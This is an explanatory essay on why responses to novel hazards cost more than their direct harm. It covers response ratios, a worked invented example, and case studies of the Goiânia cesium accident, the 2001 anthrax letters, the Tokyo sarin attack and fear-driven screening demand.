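# Why the response to a new kind of accident or attack can cost far more than the harm it did

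## What counts as direct harm, response cost and a first incident

In September 1987, two scrap collectors in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, took apart an abandoned cancer-treatment machine, and the radioactive cesium inside it killed four people. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news companies, killing five people and sickening 17. Each event hurt few people but led to far more screening, clean-up and lost trade than the number of casualties would suggest.

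Petterson, in *The Reality of Perception*, judged that Goiânia was no worse than many industrial accidents by deaths and injuries alone. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, distinguished an event's "direct harms" (deaths, injuries, disease, environmental damage) from the indirect harms caused by people's reactions to it. Their main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that the escaped radioactivity would kill anyone. The accident still devastated the utility that owned the plant, and it led to stricter rules, more public opposition and less use of reactors across the nuclear industry. Conventional risk analysis omits these indirect harms because it multiplies the probability of an event by its direct harm only.

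### Where harm stops and response starts

Direct harm means the deaths, injuries and damage that a hazard causes before anyone responds. Response cost means everything that people, firms and governments spend or lose because they react. The response ratio is response cost divided by direct harm, both in money, so at a ratio of 4 the reaction costs four dollars for each dollar of harm. The ratio is nearly meaningless unless it is given with the period it covers and whose costs it includes.

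Response costs come from official decisions as well as from fear, so dividing costs into physical loss and fear would misclassify some large ones. *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events* (Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2010) modeled a "dirty bomb", an explosive packed with radioactive material, in downtown Los Angeles. A 30-day closure for decontamination made up 97 percent of the first year's economic loss. Fear made up 1.8 percent, and the deaths, injuries and wrecked property 1.4 percent. The closure has little to do with panic, but it is a response cost because officials choose how long it lasts. The options for decontamination ranged from washing the streets with fire hoses to replacing the surfaces of buildings.

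A response can also hurt people. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and Kasperson and colleagues point out that these are the riskiest phases of operation. An injury during such a restart would be a response cost.

Other fields separate direct harm from response costs differently, so borrowing their ratios is risky. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues split the costs of online crime into direct losses, indirect losses and defense costs. They count the time victims spend resetting their accounts as a direct loss and the cleaning of infected computers as an indirect loss. By the definitions above, both are response costs. They also report that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably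 spent more than a billion dollars on spam prevention. The second figure is nearly 400 times the first, but this isn't a response ratio because the $2.7 million is the criminals' revenue, which the paper finds is generally well below victims' direct losses.

### Five kinds of response cost, and who pays them

Response costs fall into five kinds: checks, treatment, remediation, avoidance by customers, and regulation. Different people bear each cost, and many of them had nothing to do with the incident.

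Checks are the tests and examinations that establish whom or what the hazard has reached. Public agencies usually pay for the staff and instruments, as Brazil's nuclear commission did in Goiânia, and the people who come to be checked take time off work. Treatment covers care for the injured and precautionary medicine for people who might be at risk. Insurers, patients and governments share the bill. *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks* (Zacchia and Schmitt, 2018) estimates that bill at about $177 million, the largest part of it for people with no indication of exposure. Since treatment is a response cost even for the injured, anyone who puts a money value on an injury has to leave out the hospital bill to avoid counting it twice.

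Remediation makes a contaminated or compromised place or system usable again, and its cost includes the loss of use in the meantime. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* puts the cost after the anthrax letters at about $320 million. The owner normally pays, or the taxpayer if the owner is a public body or cannot afford it. Sometimes nobody volunteers, as in Goiânia, where Petterson found that agencies mostly claimed some other agency was responsible.

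Avoidance is the business lost when customers, tourists and investors go elsewhere or withdraw altogether. It also hurts sellers whose goods have nothing wrong with them. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious cheese, because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated, rival French cheesemakers at first celebrated. Kasperson and colleagues report that worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25 percent, regardless of who had made it.

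Regulation covers new rules and the standing public programs that go with them. Firms pay to comply and pass some of the cost on in their prices, and taxpayers fund the inspectors and the programs. This kind of cost can last for decades, and it is the hardest to attribute to a single event. *Avoiding the Plague*, a study by the think tank CSBA of American plans against bioterrorism, puts federal spending on the threat at about $8 billion in fiscal 2007, some 330 percent more in real terms than before September 11, 2001. The first anthrax letters went out a week after the September 11 attacks, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the letters.

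Compensation moves a loss from the victim to whoever pays, and the only new cost is the lawyers' fees. Compensation is therefore not a sixth kind of cost, and adding it to the total would count the victim's loss twice.

### One incident, eight ratios

In an invented case, a factory in a fishing port releases a toxic dust that few people have heard of. Two people die, and the other injuries and damage come to $1.6 million. Over the next year, checks cost $10 million, treatment $5 million and remediation $25 million. Buyers avoid the port's fish, so its fishing companies lose $60 million in sales, $45 million of which goes to other ports along the coast. New rules on handling the dust cost $20 million a year for ten years, starting at once. Response cost in the first year is therefore $120 million, counting all $60 million in lost sales.

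Calculating a ratio requires putting a price on the two deaths. Policy analysts use the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This is the current US figure for analyses with 2025 as their base year, under the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the global average for 2024 was 3.76 million international dollars, a unit that adjusts for purchasing power.

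At $14.2 million per life, direct harm in the port is $30 million and the ratio is 4. At $3.76 million, treating the two kinds of dollar as equal, direct harm is about $9.1 million and the ratio is 13. The value placed on a life rises with income, so the same response to the same deaths would look more out of proportion in a poorer country. An agency can also decline to put a price on health. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop pricing health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. If the deaths in the port are given no dollar value, the ratio is 75.

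Counting only lost economic output can also make the direct harm look smaller. In the Los Angeles model, the bomb kills 180 people and seriously injures 270. Giesecke and colleagues put the lost output from these casualties, plus the property damage, at $27 million. At the 2012 American value of a statistical life, the deaths alone would be valued at about $1.6 billion.

The period counted matters as much as the value placed on a life. Counting ten years of the port's new rules instead of one raises their cost from $20 million to $200 million and the ratio from 4 to 10. (Discounting future costs at 5 percent a year brings the ratio back to 8.7.) The effect is larger in the dirty-bomb model, where fear costs Los Angeles County $35 million in the first year but about $15.35 billion over roughly a decade, as investors and customers stay wary. Nearly all of that later loss comes from one assumption,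 that investors will keep demanding a higher return to invest in the affected district, so the ten-year figure is a poor forecast of what a real bomb would cost.

When a scare cuts sales of one product, some of that spending can move to others, so the product's lost sales can overstate the total loss. In September 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration told people not to eat bagged spinach, after contaminated leaves had made people ill. The outbreak eventually made 204 people ill and killed three, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Outbreak Linked to Spinach Forces Reassessment of Food Safety Practices*. The service's *Consumers' Response to the 2006 Foodborne Illness Outbreak Linked to Spinach* uses supermarket scanner data from the 140 weeks before the warning and the 68 weeks from the warning on. Spinach sales fell by $202.5 million up to the end of 2007, the service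 found, but lettuce sales rose by $141.9 million, leaving a net loss of $60.6 million. *Consumer Response to a Food Safety Shock* (2009) reports that spending fell by 20 percent for bagged spinach but by only 1 percent for leafy greens as a whole.

The right figure depends on whose loss is being measured. A spinach grower cares about the $202.5 million, and a supermarket that stocks both vegetables cares about the $60.6 million. One region's loss can likewise be another's gain. James Giesecke noted in Monash University's *Terrorism's economic impact* that regional economies compete for customers, businesses and employees. His model covers only the county, so a firm that moved from Los Angeles to San Diego would show up only as a loss. In the invented port, the mayor has good reason to count all $60 million of lost fish sales. The national finance ministry would count only the $15 million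 in sales that did not move elsewhere, and even that overstates the damage, because boats that stay in harbor use no fuel.

| Costs included | Ratio at $14.2 million per life | Ratio at $3.76 million per life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year, all lost sales | 4.0 | 13.2 |
| One year, leaving out sales that moved | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Ten years, all lost sales | 10.0 | 32.9 |
| Ten years, leaving out sales that moved | 8.5 | 28.0 |

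The dust, the deaths and the spending are the same in every cell, and the highest ratio is thirteen times the lowest.

### Why a high ratio is not proof of waste

Suppose the $15 million the port spent on checks and treatment saved three lives. Without that spending, five people would have died instead of two, direct harm would have been $72.6 million, and the first year's response would have cost $105 million. The ratio of response cost to direct harm would have been about 1.4, which looks more sensible than 4, but the two together would have come to $177.6 million instead of $150 million. The checks and treatment left the port better off even though they raised the ratio, because preventing deaths reduces the direct harm by which the response cost is divided.

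A very low response ratio can be a sign of a disaster. In *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (1997), Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid modeled an anthrax attack that exposes 100,000 people, none of whom gets preventive drugs. Hospital and outpatient bills come to about $196 million, and productivity lost to illness and death comes to about $26 billion. The response ratio is therefore below 0.01, though these figures leave out clean-up and lost trade. Giving preventive drugs early would raise the ratio and reduce the total cost.

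Real events rarely allow such a clean comparison, because nobody observes the deaths that a response prevented. About 32,000 people began antibiotics after the anthrax letters. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reported no further cases at the sites where exposed people took them. The drugs may have worked, but it may also be that most of the 32,000 had breathed in too few spores to fall ill. Judging a response excessive requires an estimate of the harm it prevented, which the ratio does not include.

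### Three meanings of "first"

Here, "first incident" means the first event of its kind to become widely known, because people react to what they hear about. It need not be the first ever to happen or the first to do so much damage.

The anthrax letters were a first incident only if the incident is defined narrowly. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* (Dewan, Fry and colleagues, 2002) describes the Florida patients at the start of the attacks as the first-ever cases of inhaled anthrax from contaminated envelopes. But American health officials had long dealt with anthrax itself. *Epidemiologic Responses to Anthrax Outbreaks* reviews field investigations going back to 1950, and in nine of those outbreaks a total of 136 people took preventive antibiotics.

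About 29 outbreaks from leafy greens came before the 2006 spinach outbreak, according to barfblog, a food-safety blog, which calls 2006 the tipping point. The outbreak's severity may be part of the reason. The six outbreaks the blog lists for 1999 made 221 people ill in total, slightly more than the 204 in 2006, but none made more than 65 people ill. So the 2006 outbreak may have been both the first that most shoppers noticed and the first of its size, and the illness counts alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

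Goiânia is hard to classify as a first incident because it came about 17 months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, so it was neither the first widely noticed radiation accident nor the most severe. Calling it a first requires choosing a narrower class, such as accidents with abandoned medical equipment, and checking that nothing similar came before, though any event is a first if the class is narrow enough.

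### The cases that people remember

Goiânia and the anthrax letters are famous largely because of the huge response to them, so we can't use them to estimate how often a first incident draws one. Suppose that over some decades fifty new hazards each produce a first incident, and five of the fifty draw a huge response. Reporters, historians and risk researchers write about those five. Anyone who later collects well-known first incidents will find that all of them drew a huge response, and would have found the same if the true rate had been forty-five in fifty. The list is still good evidence of how the costs of a response arise and who bears them.

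Kasperson and colleagues name several serious hazards that drew little public interest, including indoor radon and highly carcinogenic mold toxins in peanut butter. They also observe that a train wreck can kill many people without much disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends. They wrote that it was still to be tested whether a theory could predict which events would draw a large reaction.

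A fairer sample would pick incidents by the hazard, before looking at the response. The anthrax review comes closer to that than a list of famous cases does, and it includes some very cheap responses. In at least five investigations, doctors stopped the preventive drugs once they knew more about the risk. In 1979, a worker at a rendering plant, which processes animal carcasses, put a large bottle of the antibiotic tetracycline on a lunchroom table, and colleagues worried about anthrax helped themselves. Even this sample leans toward incidents that caused some concern, because investigators can only visit outbreaks that somebody has reported.

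## Requests for screening from people who were not exposed

For just over two weeks, nobody in Goiânia knew there had been an accident. When the news came out, about a tenth of the city's population lined up for a radiation check, and almost all of them were not contaminated. *The Radiological Accident in Goiania*, a 1988 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reconstructs the events from interviews.

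### Two weeks without a diagnosis

A private radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises around the end of 1985 and left a treatment machine behind without telling the licensing authority. The machine contained about 93 grams of a radioactive cesium salt, which dissolves easily and crumbles to a fine powder. Most of the old building was demolished, but the treatment rooms were still standing and anyone could walk in.

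By September 13, 1987, the two scrap collectors had removed the machine's core and taken it home in a wheelbarrow. Both soon began vomiting and blamed something they had eaten. On September 15, a doctor diagnosed one of them with an allergic reaction to bad food. The other man kept working on the core in his garden. He pierced the capsule with a screwdriver, thought the contents might be gunpowder, and tried to light them.

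On September 18 he sold the pieces to a junkyard. That night its manager noticed a blue glow from the capsule and took it into his house. Relatives and neighbors came to look, and some took home fragments the size of rice grains. Several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The manager's six-year-old niece handled it while eating and later died. When the manager's wife fell ill, hospital staff decided that she too was allergic to something she had eaten.

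She worked out the cause before the doctors did. On September 28 she and a junkyard employee took the remains of the source by bus to the public health department, where she put the bag on a doctor's desk and told him it was "killing her family". She later died too. Meanwhile, a doctor at the hospital for tropical diseases had begun to suspect that his patients' skin lesions were radiation burns. The next morning a visiting physicist borrowed a radiation meter from an office that prospected for uranium. The meter went off the scale whichever way he pointed it, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He reached the health department just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

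That evening the authorities chose the city's Olympic stadium to isolate patients and check everyone else. Overnight they cordoned off the contaminated areas, and rumors spread. Residents woke on September 30 with no coherent explanation for the cordons in their district, and many went to the stadium. When a senior radiation specialist flew in that afternoon, there had still been no public announcement.

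*Goiania Incident Case Study* (Petterson, 1988) dates the general panic to the following day, when a well-known television journalist in São Paulo broadcast a long, emotional and exaggerated report. Petterson, an anthropologist who visited the city that November and again the next spring, found that officials had needed a telephone hotline to handle nearly 1,400 calls a day. Barretto and Fonseca (2023) write that residents came to believe the entire city was contaminated, including the water supply, the zoo and the schools, and that some news reports compared the accident to Chernobyl.

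### The line at the stadium

Technicians checked each visitor quickly by passing a detector about the size of a hair dryer over the person's body. Over two months they screened more than 112,000 people at the stadium, according to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*, a summary of the agency's report. That was about 11 percent of the city's population, based on figures in the Radiation Studies Branch's *Psychological First Aid in Radiation Disasters*, an American training course.

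The IAEA counted 249 people with contamination, about one in every 450 screened, and four of them died. Even that rate overstates the danger, because Petterson found that 120 of the 249 had cesium only on their shoes or other clothing. Twenty people needed hospital treatment, which is at most one for every 5,600 screened, since some of them were in the hospital before the screening began.

The people who came later had a much lower chance of a positive result than these averages suggest. According to the IAEA, the stadium team had found 249 contaminated people by October 3, four days after screening started, and 249 is also the agency's final total. If both figures are right, nearly two months of further screening found no one else who was contaminated. Someone may have written the final total into the account of the first week by mistake. But the serious cases certainly came early. On the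 first night, stadium staff identified 22 people as possibly highly exposed, nearly all of them from the junkyards, the houses nearby or the families involved.

The number screened is less certain than it looks. Petterson gives 125,800, which lowers the yield to 2.0 per 1,000, and his count runs to late April 1988, so it may include people who came after the agency stopped counting. He also reports that some people came back every day. If the technicians counted visits, the number of separate people was smaller than either figure. Stone (2007), in *The “Worried Well” Response to CBRN Events*, suspects from the round numbers in circulation that nobody kept clear records. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Stone was a clinical social worker in the US Air Force.)

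According to Petterson, about 5,000 of the first 60,000 people screened (8.3 percent) had symptoms such as vomiting, diarrhea or a rash around the neck, and none of the 5,000 was contaminated. He considered this his most important finding about individuals, but it comes from a personal communication, so there is no published record to check it against. Classification may also partly explain why none was contaminated, because anyone who was both vomiting and contaminated would have been listed as a radiation patient.

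Most of the 5,000 people in Goiânia who reported symptoms told the technicians that these had begun before the news broke, when they had nothing to be afraid of. Petterson suspected that many had ordinary complaints and blamed them on cesium after hearing about the accident. This is plausible, because in a city of a million, thousands of people have an upset stomach or a rash in any two weeks, and those people had more reason than their neighbors to get checked. The city's doctors, conversely, had just mistaken radiation sickness for a food allergy. Fear can also make people ill, and the Radiation Studies Branch reports that some people fainted while they waited.

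Screening at the stadium also missed people who should have come. Teams surveying the contaminated sites met residents who were significantly contaminated and knew they were at high risk, but had stayed away. Petterson describes some of them as not believing in radiation. Many scrap collectors stayed away because they were afraid of what their neighbors would do to them as carriers of the contamination.

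### Did officials send people to the stadium?

Petterson insists that the state and federal governments did nothing to encourage people to come for screening and worked hard to discourage them. He treats the whole screening effort as a response to perceived risk. Stone doesn't believe that the governments discouraged people. He points out that Petterson gives no examples, and he finds it hard to imagine that staff facing angry crowds did not urge people to get screened. Stone says the authorities told anyone who might have been exposed to go to the stadium.

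Stone and Petterson are partly describing different people. The IAEA reports that officials identified people who might have been contaminated and sent them to the stadium, while many others tried to go there for reassurance. Stone's account of the first night and Petterson's account of the crowds that followed can therefore both be right.

According to the Radiation Studies Branch, 74 percent of the people screened came spontaneously because they feared radiation. The other 26 percent, about 29,000 people, must have had some other reason. Evacuation could explain few of these cases, since officials evacuated only about 200 people from their homes. Some of the 29,000 wanted a document to show to others. Perhaps employers, doctors or officials sent many of the rest, but none of these sources gives a breakdown.

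One of Petterson's own stories is also evidence against his argument. A local health official told a newspaper that pregnant women and small children should stay at home. Readers took the advice as a sign of danger, and anxious pregnant women rushed to the stadium. Petterson may well be right that officials wanted fewer people to come, but closing streets without explanation and giving advice like this brought more.

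### Screening was cheap and stigma was expensive

No one published a separate cost for the screening. Petterson reports that the federal government spent about 400 million cruzados, or $2.85 million at the exchange rate he used, on monitoring, clean-up and treatment together. Published estimates of the state's costs ran to more than $14 million. Staff spent more than 130,000 hours on monitoring and clean-up. If each of the 112,000 visitors spent just 70 minutes traveling and standing in line, the public spent about as many hours as the staff did. The true average was probably longer, because people crossed the city to be checked.

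Clean-up cost more than the technical risk justified, partly because of public fear. The IAEA reports that officials, under strong political and public pressure, set the limits for remaining radiation well below what a cost-benefit analysis would have supported. Workers demolished seven houses and stripped the topsoil from large areas. Cleaning up the 93 grams of cesium salt produced 3,500 cubic meters of radioactive waste, more than 275 truckloads, which the agency attributes to the strict limits.

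Stigma lowered the prices of goods from the region. Within two weeks of the television broadcast, wholesale prices for some of the state's farm produce had fallen by as much as half, although the farms were outside the city and none of their produce ever proved to be contaminated. Prices for clothing, textiles and other manufactured goods from in and around Goiânia fell by about 40 percent.

Petterson traced the fall in farm prices to sales between farmers and wholesalers. Wholesalers told worried farmers that food from the state would be hard to sell, bought it at a deep discount, and resold it in the rest of Brazil at close to the normal price, so they gained a good part of what the farmers lost. After about a month the farmers found out. They agreed through a local business council to refuse low offers, and prices recovered to about 90 percent of their old level by January. Manufacturers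 got around the problem by cutting off their labels and sewing on false ones.

The size of the loss is uncertain. In his full report, Petterson puts the drop in taxed sales for October and November at a billion cruzados, or $7 million. In his shorter article, he converts the same billion to $20 million. The cruzado was losing value very fast, and the two conversions imply rates of about 140 and 50 to the dollar. The $20 million figure is probably nearer the truth, because the sales fell in late 1987, when a dollar still bought far fewer than 140 cruzados. At the lower rate, the federal bill of 400 million cruzados may have been closer to $8 million. Petterson thought the loss in untaxed trade, which made up most of the economy, was several times greater, but he had no records to show it.

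These sums are too uncertain to turn into a response ratio, because the largest is a guess and some of the others overlap. Petterson's totals also call for caution because Nevada, which opposed a federal plan to bury nuclear waste in the state, paid for part of his work. He did, however, report recoveries as well as losses. Hotels in Goiânia had about 40 percent of their rooms empty for six weeks but were close to normal by his second visit. At Caldas Novas, a hot-springs resort an hour's drive away, occupancy fell by about a third and recovered within two months. Farm prices, however, were still about 10 percent down in April, enough to wipe out the profit on many products.

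Residents of Goiânia faced stigma when they left the city. Hotels in São Paulo and Manaus refused to register them, airline pilots refused to fly with them on board, and bus drivers turned them away. People threw stones at cars with Goiânia license plates. In the city, a crowd stoned the hearse carrying the six-year-old girl because they feared her body would contaminate the cemetery. In a May 1988 survey of the area, 59 percent of Goiânia's residents said they had faced discrimination outside the city.

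More people in Goiânia sought screening because doctors and dentists routinely refused patients without a certificate that they were free of contamination, and traders wanted certificates for their goods. More than 8,000 residents asked for and received official certificates for themselves, their homes or their products. The certificates had a mixed effect, because many Brazilians assumed they were forged or meaningless. Some even took a certificate as a sign that its holder had been worried enough to need one.

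### Tokyo and the "worried well"

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five subway trains in Tokyo. Stone reports that 278 hospitals and clinics saw 5,510 patients. Ambulances brought only 688 of them; the rest walked in or came by taxi or private car. St. Luke's International Hospital received 500 patients within an hour. The city's hospitals did not learn that the poison was sarin until 11 a.m., three hours after the attack.

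The attack became a standard example of a medical system overwhelmed by people with nothing wrong with them. The analyst Amy Smithson described 85 percent of the patients as psychogenic cases, meaning their symptoms came from the mind. An American delegation to Japan put the share without signs of exposure at 75 percent, and two military researchers put it at 73.9 percent. Stone tried to get the documents behind the two lower figures but could not get either.

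He suspects that some researchers counted everyone who was not admitted to a hospital, and the figures support him. Hospitals admitted 1,046 of the 5,510 patients, which leaves 81 percent as outpatients. Doctors classed 17 patients as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderate, which also leaves 81 percent below "moderate". But a patient had to be unable to walk to count as moderately ill, so the 81 percent would include someone who walked into a hospital vomiting and half blind from sarin.

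St. Luke's sent home 524 people with irritated eyes after the sarin attack. It saw 641 patients on the day of the attack, so if all 524 came that day, more than four-fifths of the day's patients went home with a typical symptom of sarin poisoning. Everything looked so dark to one commuter that he thought the lights in his office had failed. Hospital staff put him on a drip and later told everyone in the waiting room who felt all right to go home. Another man started vomiting after he walked past a subway station, and a doctor told him he had a cold. Three years later, researchers found lasting damage to the nervous system, including worse memory, in outpatients whom doctors had classed as having low exposure.

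Some of the 5,510 surely had no exposure, but nobody knows how many. The claims of 75 to 85 percent are better evidence of how many patients were well enough to go home than of how many were unexposed.

Cases like these are why Stone objects to the label "worried well". The term comes from general practice, where it describes patients who use a lot of care without having a disease. After a chemical attack or a radiation accident, it covers people with mild poisoning, people who may have been exposed but have no symptoms yet, people with stress disorders, hypochondriacs and the occasional fraud. Many of those with mild poisoning are not well, and those who may have been exposed can't know whether they are. Stone prefers "low risk patients". A doctor still has to judge the risk, but can do so when the patient arrives by asking where they were at the time.

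Patients are often judged "well" only in hindsight. A researcher who reads a patient's chart years later can see that the visit was unnecessary, but might have told the same patient to come in on the day. Counts of these patients also mix people who came on their own with people whom officials sent, which is an especially large problem with the anthrax letters, and they leave out exposed people who never came. Stone searched for a scientifically valid study of such patients and did not find one. Planners have nonetheless warned of up to 20 unaffected patients for each affected patient. In Goiânia, about 450 people were screened for each contaminated person, but nearly all of them needed only a few moments with a detector, so that ratio is a poor guide to how many hospital beds to keep free.

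### When is it reasonable to ask for a check?

Stone argues that most of the people who asked to be checked were behaving rationally. They could not see or feel the hazard, so they could not rule out exposure by themselves. Their symptoms were little help, because vomiting and diarrhea can come from radiation sickness or food poisoning, and at least seven of the symptoms that American health officials list for sarin also occur in a panic attack. Doctors misdiagnosed real cases in both Goiânia and Tokyo, and official information was late, contradictory or missing.

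The case for screening is weaker for someone on the far side of Goiânia who knew nobody in the scrap trade than for a neighbor of the junkyard. Suppose that a visit to the stadium for screening takes four hours, and that finding a serious contamination in time saves 20 years of life. The average chance of serious contamination among the people screened was one in 5,600, so a check would save an average of about 31 hours of life, well over the four hours spent. But Petterson found that significant contamination was almost entirely limited to the scrap trade and people who had been in contact with the first victims. If the distant resident's chance was one in a million, a check would save an average of about ten minutes, much less than the visit takes.

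On September 30, however, the resident could not have known that the chance was so small. People had been moving the source around the city for two weeks, by wheelbarrow and by bus, and fragments of it had gone to several families. The junkyard manager's mother-in-law had carried contamination to her home some distance outside the city. With these numbers, the visit breaks even at a chance of about one in 44,000, and someone who had heard nothing from the authorities could reasonably fear that the chance was that high. So Stone's argument holds even for the distant resident, at least in the first days.

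The argument for screening people who were not exposed was weaker by October 3. The teams had found the main contaminated sites by then, and a helicopter survey of the whole urban area found only one more, a minor one. A map of those sites would have removed the medical reason for most of the city to come, if people believed it. Petterson thought they would not have, because Brazilians generally assumed that their government would cover up such an accident. Even a resident who trusted the map and was certain of being uncontaminated might have needed a certificate to see a dentist. The argument is weakest for the people who came back every day.

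In Tokyo, people who lived far from the attack could more easily tell whether they had been exposed. The sarin was on five trains on one morning, so once the news was out, most people could rule out direct exposure by remembering how they had got to work.

Going for screening can make sense for the visitor but still be bad for everyone else. At first only five people were available in Goiânia for radiation checks and related work, and the IAEA reports that the crowds strained the few instruments and staff at the stadium. Each unaffected person in line lengthened the wait for anyone who had cesium on their skin. One technician told Petterson that going to the stadium was perhaps the riskiest thing a resident could do after the accident, because they were most likely to meet a contaminated person there.

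## Testing, treatment and decontamination after the anthrax letters

The people who feared contamination from the Goiânia accident lived in one city and could all go to one stadium. The anthrax letters went through the mail, which reaches the whole country, so people asked for tests and drugs even in states where nobody found spores.

The sender mailed at least four letters, two to New York news organizations on September 18, 2001, and two to US senators on October 9. Investigators suspect there were others, including one to American Media, the Florida tabloid publisher where the first victim worked. *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, reports 22 cases of anthrax. Eleven people had the skin form, which antibiotics readily cure. The other 11 had the inhaled form, and five of them died. Nine of the 22 worked for the Postal Service.

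Simpson's report for Congress, *Anthrax-Contaminated Facilities* (2005), gives 23 cases. The extra case is probably a Texas laboratory worker who caught skin anthrax in 2002 while handling samples for the investigation, which would make that infection a result of the response.

### Calls and suspicious powders

Staff at the emergency center of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded 11,063 calls about bioterrorism between October 8 and November 11. Mott, Treadwell and colleagues (2002), in *Call-Tracking Data and the Public Health Response to Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax*, found that the most common question was whether an anthrax vaccine was available. Calls peaked at 858 on October 16, the day after an aide opened the letter to Senator Tom Daschle.

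Staff answered most callers from prepared texts and referred 882 calls, or 8 percent, to a second team, which averaged nine people and included doctors and epidemiologists. Three-quarters of these referred calls involved no direct contact with a contaminated place and no symptoms that a health professional had judged compatible with anthrax. None of the 882 calls turned out to involve a confirmed case. The CDC learned of the real cases from its field teams and from calls to its director.

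Most of these calls were fear-driven demand, meaning requests for checks, treatment or information from people who turn out to be unaffected, whether or not they had good reason to ask (Stone would say that many did). The phone line was still a sensible precaution. Mott and colleagues point out that a similar line had picked up 38 percent of the confirmed cases during an outbreak of hantavirus, a lung infection. Of the calls where staff noted who was calling, 27 percent came from physicians.

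The Illinois health department's laboratories tested 1,496 environmental samples between October 8 and the end of the year and found no anthrax in any of them. *Fear of Bioterrorism and Implications for Public Health Preparedness* (Dworkin, Ma and Golash, 2003) reports that people handed in coffee creamer, doughnut powder, a frozen dinner and a computer keyboard. One woman intercepted a letter from her husband's lover and submitted it unopened as suspicious mail.

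About 45 percent of the Illinois samples arrived in the two weeks after October 29, when the attorney general and the director of the FBI told the public to be on "highest alert" for terrorism. That was nearly three times the average rate for the period. The alert was probably not the only cause, because submissions had been rising for weeks, and on October 31 a New York hospital worker with no known exposure died of inhaled anthrax. The laboratories trained more staff and extended their hours but still fell behind. Repeated phone calls from people waiting for results slowed the work further.

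Idaho tested a much smaller share of the items that worried people. Its emergency communications center received no calls about biological hazards from August 1 to October 7, then 133 about suspicious powders by the end of the year. For each one, operators set up a conference call among health officials, police, the FBI and hazardous-materials specialists. They asked questions such as whether there was a written threat and who the apparent target was (Tengelsen, Hudson and colleagues, 2002, *Coordinated Response to Reports of Possible Anthrax Contamination, Idaho, 2001*). If a package had a return address, the officer at the scene contacted the sender and asked what was in it.

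Only 50 of the 133 calls led to a laboratory test, and all 50 were negative. Even so, the state had to train 11 more people to help its three microbiologists. The laboratory reported results to the communications center, which passed them on, so fewer people phoned the laboratory.

Illinois tested about 120 samples per million residents, and Idaho tested items from about 39 incidents per million. Some of the gap may exist because one incident can produce several samples. In Illinois, FBI agents had to judge a threat credible before the laboratory would accept a sample, but the frozen dinner suggests that their standard was not very high.

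### How many people took antibiotics?

Zacchia and Schmitt estimated medical spending at $177 million and attributed the largest part of it to people who sought preventive drugs on their own initiative. They worked from journal articles and news reports, and made low, high and best estimates where data were missing. Their result depends heavily on how many people obtained drugs this way, and the evidence on that is contradictory.

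Polls suggested that very few Americans obtained antibiotics. Gallup found that 2 to 3 percent had taken steps such as trying to get them. In late October, the Harvard School of Public Health (2001) found that about 5 percent had obtained them. Another Harvard survey found that someone had obtained them in 4 percent of households nationally, and in 12 percent of the households of Washington-area residents affected by the incidents.

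But 4 percent of the country's roughly 105 million households is 4.2 million. If a doctor's visit and the pills together cost $400, those households would have spent about $1.7 billion, nearly ten times Zacchia and Schmitt's total. The polls are probably too high, though, because when a behavior is rare, a few respondents in every hundred who misremember or misread the question can outnumber the people who really did it.

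Prescription counts give a lower estimate. *Patients' request for and emergency physicians' prescription of antimicrobial prophylaxis for anthrax* (M'ikanatha, Julian and colleagues, 2005) cites a national study that found about 160,000 more prescriptions in 2001 than in 2000 for ciprofloxacin and 96,000 more for doxycycline, the two main drugs for preventing anthrax. At $400 each, the extra prescriptions would come to $102 million, more than half of the $177 million.

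The estimate based on doctors' own reports is far lower still. Belongia, Kieke and colleagues (2005), in *Demand for Prophylaxis after Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax Cases, 2001*, surveyed clinicians in Minnesota and Wisconsin, where nobody had found anthrax. Of the 210 who saw outpatients, 28 percent said someone had asked them for antibiotics, but only 4 percent supplied any, to a total of 11 people. The researchers estimated that clinicians in the two states gave out about 520 courses. Scaled up by population, that is about 14,500 courses nationwide, or $6 million.

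The two states were far from the attacks, so the national figure must be higher. But M'ikanatha and colleagues found much the same pattern in Pennsylvania, which borders New Jersey, where the sender mailed the letters. Two-thirds of the 97 emergency physicians they interviewed had received requests, and those who agreed reported prescribing to only 23 patients.

Either method could be badly wrong. Belongia and colleagues surveyed doctors a year after the events, and a doctor who had prescribed ciprofloxacin might not have wanted to say so. But they also found that prescriptions for ciprofloxacin and related drugs in the two states were 22 percent higher in October 2001 than a year earlier, while antibiotic use in general also rose, so some of the national increase may have had nothing to do with anthrax. Zacchia and Schmitt's ranking of the costs is plausible if the pharmacy data are roughly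 right, but hard to defend if the doctors' answers are.

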